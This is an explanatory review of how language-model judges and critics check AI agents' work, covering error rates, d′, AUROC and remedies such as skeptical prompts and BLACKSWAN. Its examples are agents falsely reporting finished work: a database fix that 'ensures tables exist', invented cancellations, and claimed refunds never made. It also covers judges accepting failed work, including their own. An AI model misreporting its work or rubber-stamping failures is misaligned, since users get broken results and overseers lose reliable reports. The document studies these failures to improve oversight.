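# Mandated skepticism and adversarial critics in judging the work of AI agents

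## What an agent judge decides and how its mistakes are counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and calling other programs, then delivers a result, usually with a short report of what it did. Agents produce work faster than people can inspect it, so developers increasingly give the inspection to a second language model, called an *agent judge*. The judge reads the finished work, or an action the agent proposes to take, and accepts or rejects it. A *critic* is a model whose narrower job is to find faults. Its objections may inform a judge's verdict or serve as the verdict. Many agent judges accept failed work too readily, and researchers have responded with methods that force disagreement. It is still unclear whether these methods improve judgement or only increase rejections, and finding out requires counting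 a judge's mistakes carefully.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from the logs of real software projects in which a user had errors about missing database tables. The coding agent added calls to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program looks for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its own routine only after being challenged. The routine was discarding every block of database code because each block began with a comment, so the added calls created no tables. Of the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled and checked, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

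A judge in this position has to decide whether the tables now exist. Whether the report is honest is a separate question, since an agent can describe unfinished work accurately, or finish the job and misreport a detail. The agent's own tests may be little help either. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software over several stages, 52.9% of stages passed hidden tests when the agent's own final test had passed, compared with 47.9% when it had failed.

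### What the verdict is for

A verdict can be used to decide whether work is delivered. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reviewing model estimates the chance that a code change (a patch) is correct, and the system automatically accepts patches with high estimates and sends the rest to a human. A false acceptance reaches the user, as in the database case, while a false rejection takes up human time that the automatic check was meant to save.

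The verdict can also go back to the agent as feedback for another attempt. Reflexion, for example, keeps verbal feedback in memory for the next trial, and CRITIC uses external tools to check and revise an output. In these loops, a false acceptance ends the process too early, while a false rejection makes the agent revise correct work, which it may well break.

The third use is as a reward in training, where the verdict becomes a number and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains such a judge to score a coding agent's work without running any tests. Mistakes can do more damage here than in the other uses, because the agent can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas false acceptances that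 the agent can learn to trigger may wreck it. In one controlled experiment it describes, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems at the first attempt, against 85.6% with a sound checker.

### Two ways of being wrong

An agent's work is either correct or failed, and the judge either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), where a judge decided whether to accept each of an agent's 229 runs on retail tasks.

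| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 76 | 16 (false rejections) | 92 |
| Failed work | 54 (false acceptances) | 83 | 137 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, here 54 of 137, or 39%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct runs that it rejects, here 16 of 92, or 17%. The *precision of acceptance* is the share of accepted runs that are correct, here 76 of 130, or 58%, which is higher than the agent's *base rate* of success, the 40% of all runs that were correct.

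A judge's error rate depends on the denominator. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* itself gives a "false-pass rate" of 21%, about half the 39% above, for the same judge on the same runs. The lower figure is a share of all 229 runs rather than of the failed ones, and it leaves out six failures in which the agent never claimed to have finished.

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know which runs were correct. They take this from hidden tests, the final state of a database, or experts, and each of these can err, so a judge's error rate is always relative to another imperfect check. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software bugs. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, notes that two experts who labelled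 the same 84 runs of web agents agreed on 89% of them.

### Which outcome is "positive"

The two rates go by several names, and the same name can refer to different rates in different papers. Li treats acceptance as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a failed patch that the judge accepted. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, also count valid work as positive, but they report the true positive and true negative rates, which the reader must subtract from 1 to get the error rates. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), treats rejection as the positive outcome, so a "hit" is a flawed piece of work that the judge caught and a "false alarm" is a sound one that it rejected.

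| Source | Positive outcome | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | accept | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Gupta and Joshi | accept (reward) | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Jain and colleagues | accept | 1 − true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Chen and colleagues | reject | 1 − hit rate | false alarm rate |

"False negative" is the easiest term to misread. Li uses it for correct work that a judge rejected. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies the faults judges miss in transaction agents' conversations, it means a fault the judge missed, which is a false acceptance. The two false negative rates therefore measure opposite errors and shouldn't be compared directly.

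### Why accuracy is not enough

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, doesn't show either rate. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on high-school students' faulty programs, and about 92.5% of the feedback was valid. A judge that accepted everything would be about 92.5% accurate but catch no failures. Given 1,000 items, 925 of them valid, a judge that rejected 60 of the 75 bad ones and 74 of the good ones would catch 80% of the failures, yet its accuracy would be 91.1%, slightly lower than that of the judge that accepted everything.

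The opposite failure, rejecting everything, also occurs in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write small programs to check agents' work, and in one batch roughly a third of the 222 checkers rejected every item, correct or not. Such a checker has a false acceptance rate of zero, and on a task where the agent nearly always fails, it would also have excellent accuracy. To avoid rewarding this, *VerifierBench* uses a score that weighs both kinds of error together and gives no credit to a checker that always gives the same answer.

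### Discrimination and threshold

Reporting both error rates doesn't explain why they change. Suppose a judge gives each piece of work a suspicion score and rejects anything that scores above a *threshold*, which the technical literature also calls the criterion. Correct work tends to score low and failed work high, but the scores vary, so a plot shows two overlapping bell-shaped humps. *Discrimination* is the distance between the humps.

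Suppose each hump has a standard deviation of one unit and the peaks are 1.5 units apart. With the line halfway between the peaks, the judge accepts 23% of failed work and rejects 23% of correct work. Moving the line half a unit towards the correct work cuts false acceptance to 11% but raises false rejection to 40%. The judge has become stricter but no better at telling correct work from failed work. Both error rates can fall together only if the humps move further apart.

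Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, supplies a measure of that distance called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(1 − false acceptance rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Both settings of the line in the example give a d′ of 1.5, as they should. The retail judge above has a d′ of about 1.2. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell failed work from correct work.

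We can use this formula to test whether a stricter judge is also better at telling valid feedback from invalid. Jain and colleagues found that most of their judges accepted more than 75% of invalid feedback and rejected less than 4% of valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 46.5% of invalid feedback, but it also rejected 16.2% of valid feedback, the most of any model. A judge with rates of exactly 75% and 4% would have a d′ of about 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is about 1.07, so nearly all of its apparent improvement over such a judge comes from a stricter threshold.

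The formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls an equal-variance estimator, assumes that both humps are normal curves with the same spread. If failed work varies more in how suspicious it looks than correct work does, moving the line alone will change the computed d′, and one cannot detect this from a single pair of error rates. Small differences in d′ are therefore weak evidence. One can instead measure a judge at many thresholds and fit the two spreads separately, as Cacioli (2026) does in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* for three language models answering factual questions. Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's output, changes only the threshold. It changed both the threshold and discrimination, so it seems unwise to assume that any intervention on a judge will affect only one of them.

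When a judge gives a score or a probability rather than a bare verdict, its accuracy can be measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of correct work gets a better score than a randomly chosen failed piece, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming that scores follow a bell curve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models under many prompts on simulated customer-service tasks, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling real successes from false ones.

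*Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match actual outcomes. Shum and colleagues give the example of a poorly calibrated score of 0.9 on work that is correct only 60% of the time. An overconfident judge can improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates by the same modest amount, but this does not change its discrimination, as measured by AUROC.

### The remedies, and the question about them

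Four remedies for over-acceptance recur in this literature. The first and simplest is to tell the critic to assume the work is faulty and look for the fault. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary reviewer gave a patch a 92% chance of being correct, and a reviewer told to find problems gave it 85%. The patch failed, but most gates would have passed it at either score. The second remedy is to assign a critic to argue against the work, even if the critic would otherwise accept it. The third is to let a set minority of a panel of judges veto the work. Jain and colleagues required four votes out of fourteen to reject. The fourth is to train a critic specifically to find faults, rather than rely on instructions to make it suspicious.

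Any of these may lower the false acceptance rate, but so does rejecting everything, so the drop has to be weighed against any rise in false rejections. Chen and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, with or without a detailed account of the checks that the recommending assistant claimed to have made. The detailed account made the judges stricter. Across the five, false acceptance fell from 1.4% to zero and false rejection rose from 39% to 60%, while d′ changed little, though d′ is unreliable when one of the error rates is this close to zero. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer false acceptances and 105 more false rejections. This is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed recommendation is at least fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

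For some work it surely does, and the balance also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A remedy is therefore worth using only if it lowers false acceptance enough to justify any rise in false rejection.

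## Evidence that judges accept failed work

All four remedies are based on the assumption that an ordinary judge, given no special instructions, accepts too much failed work. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in a study of feedback for students on 366 Python programs written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models both wrote and judged the feedback. Human experts checked about 6,000 items from six of the models and counted an item as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the program. Most of the judges accepted more than 75% of the invalid items and rejected less than 4% of the valid ones. A simple majority vote of the fourteen still accepted about 81% of the invalid items.

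This task is not agentic, because the judge reads a comment on a short program and has no tool calls, edited files or sequence of actions to inspect. The high false acceptance rates are also based on only about 450 invalid items, about 7.5% of the total, and more than a quarter of them came from GPT-4. The judges usually overestimated how much of a model's feedback was valid, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, while the experts found that 92.8% was.

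### Agents that browse the web and use a desktop

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, looked for the same pattern in about 1,300 agent runs. The runs came from VisualWebArena, where agents carry out tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advertisement and discussion sites, and OSWorld, where they use ordinary desktop programs. The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each judge read a run as a series of screenshots and actions and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure, with partial success counting as a rejection. The correct labels came from scripts that had access to the state of each environment.

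Across fourteen model settings, false acceptance rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite, and false rejection rates ranged from 4% to 20%. False acceptance exceeded false rejection in every setting. This bias toward acceptance was worse when the judge was weak or the agent was strong, and it persisted when the judge and agent came from different model families.

Some common fixes did little. With one judge on the web tasks, false acceptance was 53% when the judge reasoned step by step before answering and 52% when it took a majority vote over several answers. Voting didn't help because the judge's individual answers about failed web runs were right only about 48% of the time on average, so more votes don't reliably produce a correct majority. Removing the "partial success" label and asking for a plain success-or-failure verdict raised false acceptance to 64%.

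Andrade and colleagues call this tendency *agreement bias*, and Jain and colleagues call it agreeableness. Both names suggest *deference*, meaning that the judge accepts the agent's account of its work without enough evidence. A high false acceptance rate alone doesn't establish deference, because a judge that looks hard for faults and misses them will have the same rate. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because telling a judge to distrust the agent won't help it find faults it can't detect.

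### More information and better instructions

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study in which no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, tested whether judges improve when they get different information or clearer instructions. It mainly uses tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and focuses on *false successes*, runs in which the agent tells the customer that a refund or booking has gone through but the database shows otherwise. These made up 616 of 1,730 failed runs, and nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. Five judge models had to distinguish about 95 false successes from 105 real ones under the following conditions.

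| Condition | What the judge saw or had to do | AUROC, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Read the whole run and say whether the agent completed the task | 0.48–0.58 |
| No closing | The same, without the agent's final message | 0.52–0.64 |
| Checklist | First verify five points, such as whether every required tool call ran and whether any errors appeared | 0.49–0.58 |
| Tools only | Read only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.48–0.61 |
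| Stepwise | Go through the run turn by turn before answering | 0.46–0.59 |
| Task specification (three judges) | Read the whole run alongside the benchmark's own list of expected actions | 0.53–0.63 |

None of these conditions included an instruction to be suspicious. The study also varied the wording of the question, and one version included a warning to be cautious because agents sometimes claim to have finished when they have not carried out the required actions. That version did not score above 0.65 either, but the study gives no separate scores for it, so it is unclear whether the warning helped.

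These results show poor discrimination, which is a different problem from accepting too much. A judge that rejected every run with equal confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. On the study's second benchmark, AppWorld, in which coding agents operate personal apps, the best judge reached 0.54. But that test compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. Every run had failed, so a judge could reject all of them correctly and still score 0.5.

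The transcripts did contain usable signs of failure. On tau2-bench, a simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The study's claim that this classifier catches four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review is much less secure. The precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. In a set like the judge's, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch at most 22% of the false successes.

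### Testing judges on sound work as well

A judge may reject a failed run without having detected the fault. Mohammadi (2026) tested for this in *trajectory-judge* using a simulated support desk. A scripted agent always followed the correct procedure, and Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time, so each of the 300 faulty runs has a clean counterpart. In one setting, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 judged the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It accepted 39% of the faulty runs and rejected 33% of the clean ones.

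Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them. It still rejected between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it rejected the clean counterparts equally often. A test with only failed runs would have wrongly counted these rejections as detected faults.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It accepted 14% of the faulty runs and rejected none of the 100 clean ones. The instruction mattered as well as the extra information. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it missed 44 of 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool. It caught all of them when told to check each step.

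Most of the faults that the step-checking judge missed were invented promises. In 50 runs, the agent did everything correctly and then added a false sentence to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that was not in the records. The judge accepted 41 of these runs. It caught one of the four false sentences, an apology mentioning a voucher, in all eight runs where it appeared, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

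Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model drive the agent itself, which made the failures more natural. An automatic check marked 13 of the 60 runs as failed, and the step-checking judge accepted seven of those 13. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order, taken no further action, and written a reply that sounded as if the issue were resolved. Thirteen runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that faults inserted by a script may be easier to catch than the ones agents produce.

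Evidence from a commercial system is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using conversations that a test program generated. In one batch, the automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring faults that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. These low catch rates may not reflect over-acceptance by the judge, because the gate ignored the judge's opinion and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

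The judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations (57%). Its notes on 114 of these described problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and it scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The judge may even have flagged too many conversations, since two people who independently labelled 80 of the test program's conversations found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. The study is therefore better evidence about how to connect a judge to a gate than about deference.

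### Why judges accept

One proposed mechanism is that judges treat the agent's closing claim as evidence that the claim is true. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, three judges gave runs with confident closing language success ratings 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. Some gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but what an agent writes about its work can also sway a judge when the agent's actions stay the same. The evidence from invented promises is consistent with this mechanism. In 11 of the 41 that Mohammadi's judge missed, the judge mentioned the false sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

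But the agent's closing claim can't be the whole explanation. Removing the final message in the tau2-bench test raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and every judge was still close to guessing when all of the agent's prose was removed. The judges in the web and desktop study also tended to accept work, though they saw only screenshots and descriptions of actions, not text written directly by the agent.

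Andrade and colleagues propose that a judge rationalises whatever is already in its context. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searches for the product, clicks the first result and adds it to the cart, without sorting by price or checking out. The judge writes reasoning that justifies these steps and marks the run as a success. In a more extreme case, the judge accepts an answer that nothing in the run supports.

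The same models could describe proper behaviour when asked about the task on its own, so they appear to have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when shown a plausible-looking run. Andrade and colleagues suggest two possible causes, limitations in how models learn facts during initial training and the later training on human approval, but they did not test either directly.

### Stating the standard before reading the work

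Their remedy, *self-grounded verification*, splits the judgement into two steps. The model first receives the task and a small part of the run, such as the opening screenshot, and describes in general terms what a successful attempt should look like. It then judges the full run with that description in view. In the shopping example, the description might include sorting or filtering by price, which makes the missing step easier to notice. The method doesn't tell the judge to assume failure.

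The table gives the error rates for five of the fourteen model settings, over the web and desktop tasks together.

| Judge | False acceptance, before → after | False rejection, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% → 49% | 4% → 10% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% |
| o1 | 38% → 27% | 20% → 17% |
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% |

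False acceptance fell by 8 to 25 percentage points in all fourteen settings. False rejection rose by 1 to 6 points in thirteen of them and fell only for o1. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a stricter threshold, but probably not all of it. When calculated from the published rates, d′ rose in thirteen settings, for example from about 1.5 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini. It stayed at about 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Lite, so that judge seems only to have become stricter. Each increase is small and depends on the bell-curve assumption, and all the judges read the same runs. A real gain in discrimination is still likely, because the increases are consistent across models.

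Some of the extra false rejections come from disagreement about what counts as success. An agent told to buy the cheapest item may buy the first search result without comparing prices and happen to get the right one. The benchmark's script passes this run, but the two-step judge rejects it because the agent never confirmed the price. Whether that rejection is wrong depends on whether the user cares how the agent chose the item.

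The method also helped when the agent received the verdict as feedback. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge supervising it and 54% with a two-step judge. On OSWorld, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The two-step judge wrongly objected to a sound attempt in 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent still completed nearly all of these, and only 0.8% of the web tasks turned from success to failure. Supervision with the two-step judge used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent working alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary judge.

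It is less clear that rationalisation explains the benefit. The first step also gives the judge a set of criteria, which might help regardless of their source. However, human-written criteria for VisualWebArena did worse than the two-step method, with 47% false acceptance against 29%, at nearly the same rate of false rejection. On the customer-service tasks, judges given the benchmark's exact list of expected actions still had an AUROC of 0.63 or below. Knowing what success requires is evidently not enough if the judge doesn't check the record against it.

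### Newer models and other kinds of work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models released in 2026 as code reviewers. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, matched so that both implementations in a pair were written by the same model for the same request. A coding agent had submitted each wrong implementation as finished, but it then failed hidden tests. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and did not know which model had written the code.

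| Reviewer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Seven of the ten models leaned towards acceptance at least as heavily as most of the judges of student feedback had. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they could barely tell correct code from wrong code. GPT-6 Astra rejected both about equally often. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling them apart, but it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs.

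The reviewers were assessing the code itself, so deference to an agent's report does not explain these results well. Nearly all of them wrote tests that ran, but the tests seldom exposed the fault. Even the best reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs. The faults were also hard to find, since the agent that made each one had already missed it. When a reviewer finds nothing wrong, its verdict depends mostly on whether it accepts or rejects by default, which differs between model families.

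The lean may also differ between tasks. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards acceptance on web and desktop work, while its successors rejected roughly half of the correct code here, but the tasks and prompts also differed, so the cause is unclear. Size or training can also reverse the lean under identical instructions. In Mohammadi's support desk, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same step-checking prompt as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 397 of 400 runs, including every clean one.

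Some models lean more consistently towards acceptance when they review their own work. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and they also rejected far less of their own correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Cuadron and Gupta had removed identifying details from the code's history, so the reviewers were not simply responding to a name. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between reviewing their own work and reviewing others', but three of those four already accepted over 92% of all wrong code.

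## The case for telling the critic to assume failure

Supporters of mandated skepticism say reviewers accept too much faulty work partly because they usually ask whether the work looks right. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to "split last night's dinner bill among the attendees". The agent looks up the amount and takes the guest list from the invitation. A reviewer can confirm that the amount is right, that the list matches the invitation and that the shares add up, but the split is still wrong because one guest had cancelled by message.

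Oh and colleagues base their method, BLACKSWAN, on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan is enough to show that they aren't. By the same reasoning, a critic should work out what would show an action to be wrong, look for it, and let the action go ahead only if it finds nothing. The argument might also explain why a checklist helped the judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* so little, since each item was something to confirm.

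### Confirming and refuting prompts

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents the confirming method that Oh and colleagues use as their main comparison. The method addresses agents' common weakness of acting on assumptions about their surroundings. In 11 of 30 failed runs sampled from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, the agent had not looked up information it needed, and in another 10 it had overlooked information it already had.

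ACCORD pauses the agent before every action that would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file. A second model then reviews the action and can query the apps without altering them. This reviewer must quote each constraint in the user's request word for word, check that the action satisfies it, and resolve any ambiguity, such as which "John" the user meant. It should reject the action only if it observes a conflict, and its prompt includes the instruction "If you cannot determine correctness after observation, default to APPROVE."

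One worked example in this prompt also involves a dinner bill. The user wants to split $120 equally with three friends, and the agent is about to send $50. The reviewer calculates that each share is $30 and rejects the payment. A confirming check works well here because the constraint is in the request and the payment plainly breaks it. The cancelled guest is harder to catch because the invitation appears to show who attended.

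BLACKSWAN's prompt tells the model to argue against its own action and asks: "What could make what you just said false when it actually runs?" It lists five kinds of failure to look for:

- The action affects the wrong object.
- It covers only part of a set.
- It uses the wrong value or operation.
- Something already in the environment changes its effect.
- It leaves out something the user's words require.

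BLACKSWAN is skeptical when it looks for possible faults, but its prompt rules out generic caution and allows the model to return an empty list. The model later weighs the evidence for its suspicions neutrally, with instructions neither to defend the action nor to assume that a suspicion is true.

Other refuting prompts are harsher. *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends that a critic treat the work as refuted if it has a credible attack but can't determine whether the attack succeeds. The post reverses this rule for reported defects, so an undecided defect doesn't count. It credits such critics with finding five exploitable holes in protective software that had passed ordinary review. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how much sound work such critics would reject.

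### Anthropic's skeptical evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of using Claude models to build complete applications over several hours. When the models assessed their own work, they praised it confidently even when a person would have found it mediocre. The engineer had a separate agent judge the work instead, but this did not remove the leniency, because that agent was also a language model inclined to be generous to model-written work. Separation helped mainly because it was much easier to make an independent evaluator skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

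The system had three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the application in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then graded the stage for qualities such as functionality and visual design, and the stage failed if any grade fell below its minimum.

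In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. A stricter threshold could stop it from approving work with faults it had found, but couldn't help it find the bugs it missed.

The engineer tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, finding judgements that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed small layout problems, some unintuitive interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

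The main comparison used a one-sentence request for a program for making 2D video games. A single agent produced an application in which characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although the physics were rough and a wall blocked the way through one level.

This is an engineering report, not a controlled trial. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, let alone from its skepticism. The same engineer tuned the evaluator and assessed the results, and the report gives no error rates. More criticism was not always better. In a related experiment on web design, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

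The evaluator's usefulness also depended on the builder. When the builder was a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably, but still helpful for harder ones. In a music production program, for example, the evaluator detected that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

### How BLACKSWAN checks an action

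BLACKSWAN turns the refuting question into a fixed procedure. Like ACCORD, it lets the agent read freely but stops any action that would change the environment. The same model that proposed the action then takes it through three steps.

In the **Expect** step, the model states what the action should achieve, which gives the critic a specific claim to challenge. In the dinner example, it might write that the action will charge each attendee an equal share of last night's bill. The claim covers only that action, so that the critic does not reject a sound action because other parts of the task are unfinished.

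In the **Suspect** step, the model lists up to five specific ways the claim could be false. It must tie each one to a part of the code, such as a variable or setting, and an observation must be able to confirm it or rule it out. A useful suspicion here would be that someone on the guest list did not attend, whereas "There may be a mistake in the split" would be too vague to test. When the agent proposes to end the task, the model instead considers which parts of the task are unfinished.

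**Test.** The model looks for evidence on each suspicion, using what the agent has already seen or new read-only queries. For example, it might search the user's messages for cancellations. It must then mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. Here, a guest's cancellation confirms the suspicion about the guest list, so BLACKSWAN blocks the charge and the agent drafts a new one without that guest.

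The model has to finish its list of suspicions before it gathers any new evidence. Oh and colleagues compare this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to their hypotheses before collecting data. A model that checks doubts as it raises them tends to raise only those that look easy to resolve. It could also drop a difficult doubt without reporting it, whereas with a fixed list it has to give a verdict on every item.

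One confirmed suspicion is enough to block an action, however many others the model dismisses. If a guest did not attend, the charge is wrong even if the amount, date and arithmetic are correct. A deferred suspicion does not block the action, because some doubts can't be settled without carrying it out. For instance, no query can rule out beforehand that the network might fail during a payment. If unresolved doubts could block an action, a critic could stop almost anything by raising one that nobody can test. BLACKSWAN also defers any suspicion that rests only on another reading of the user's words.

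One published example shows how assuming failure differs from seeking confirmation. A user wants to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. The agent searches for "cancel meeting" and finds two cancellations. ACCORD's reviewer searches for "cancel", finds the same two, and approves the result. BLACKSWAN searches for phrases such as "cannot make", in case someone used different words, and finds a third email, titled "Skip this time?"

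In the other example, the user asks whether they have recently returned a crescent wrench. ACCORD's reviewer sees that the user returned a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but approves the answer "no", since the name doesn't include the word "crescent". BLACKSWAN looks up the product and finds that the shop classifies it as a crescent wrench. Oh and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how their method can succeed, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

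### Results on AppWorld

The main test used the 417 harder "challenge" tasks in AppWorld, with Qwen3.5-27B as both the agent and the critic. Oh and colleagues ran each method three times, with the model's extended reasoning on and off. The unchecked agent used ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions.

| Method | Tasks completed, thinking on | Tasks completed, thinking off | Cost per task, thinking on |
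|---|---|---|---|
| No verification (ReAct) | 58.4% | 48.0% | $0.047 |
| Confirming (ACCORD, rerun) | 63.5% | 55.0% | $0.130 |
| Refuting (BLACKSWAN) | 84.7% | 81.5% | $0.447 |

The 21-point lead over ACCORD with thinking on probably overstates the advantage. Jiang and colleagues had not released their code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and gave it one worked example of a task, as they did for every method in the table. With three examples, the rebuilt ACCORD completed 71.9% of tasks, close to the 69.8% Jiang and colleagues had reported. The lead over this version is about 13 points, which is still large.

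BLACKSWAN also beat both alternatives with three other models, although Oh and colleagues ran each only once. With the small Qwen3-4B, it raised completion from 12.2% to 27.6%, while ACCORD lowered it to 8.6%. With the much stronger GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised completion from 77.5% to 83.5%, and ACCORD made little difference. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

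With thinking on, BLACKSWAN cost 9.4 times as much per task as no verification, mostly because the model had to reread long records of its work. The added cost came to about $1.50 for each additional task completed. ACCORD added less cost but also completed fewer additional tasks, so its cost for each one was similar.

### How much the refuting question contributes

Besides asking how an action could be wrong, BLACKSWAN makes the agent read the documentation for each operation before using it and match the user's words to the operations available. To isolate the effect of the refuting question, Oh and colleagues tested four versions on the challenge tasks with thinking off. The critic asked either how the action could be wrong or what must hold for it to be right, and it either wrote out its points before testing or formed them implicitly as it went.

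| | Points written out first | Points left implicit | Gain from writing them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuting question | 81.6% | 72.7% | 8.9 |
| Confirming question | 76.0% | 72.6% | 3.4 |
| Gain from refuting | 5.6 | 0.1 | |

The refuting question added only 0.1 points by itself, but 5.6 points when the critic had to commit to its suspicions before looking at the evidence. An instruction to be skeptical may therefore have little effect if the model can form its suspicions while looking at the evidence. Oh and colleagues do not report run-to-run variation for the four versions. The full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs in the main test, so the 5.6-point gain is plausible but not firmly established.

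The weakest version completed 72.6% of tasks, compared with 48.0% for the unchecked agent. Roughly three quarters of BLACKSWAN's advantage over no verification therefore comes from features that don't depend on refutation or on setting the suspicions first. The ability to look for more evidence before acting is probably one of them.

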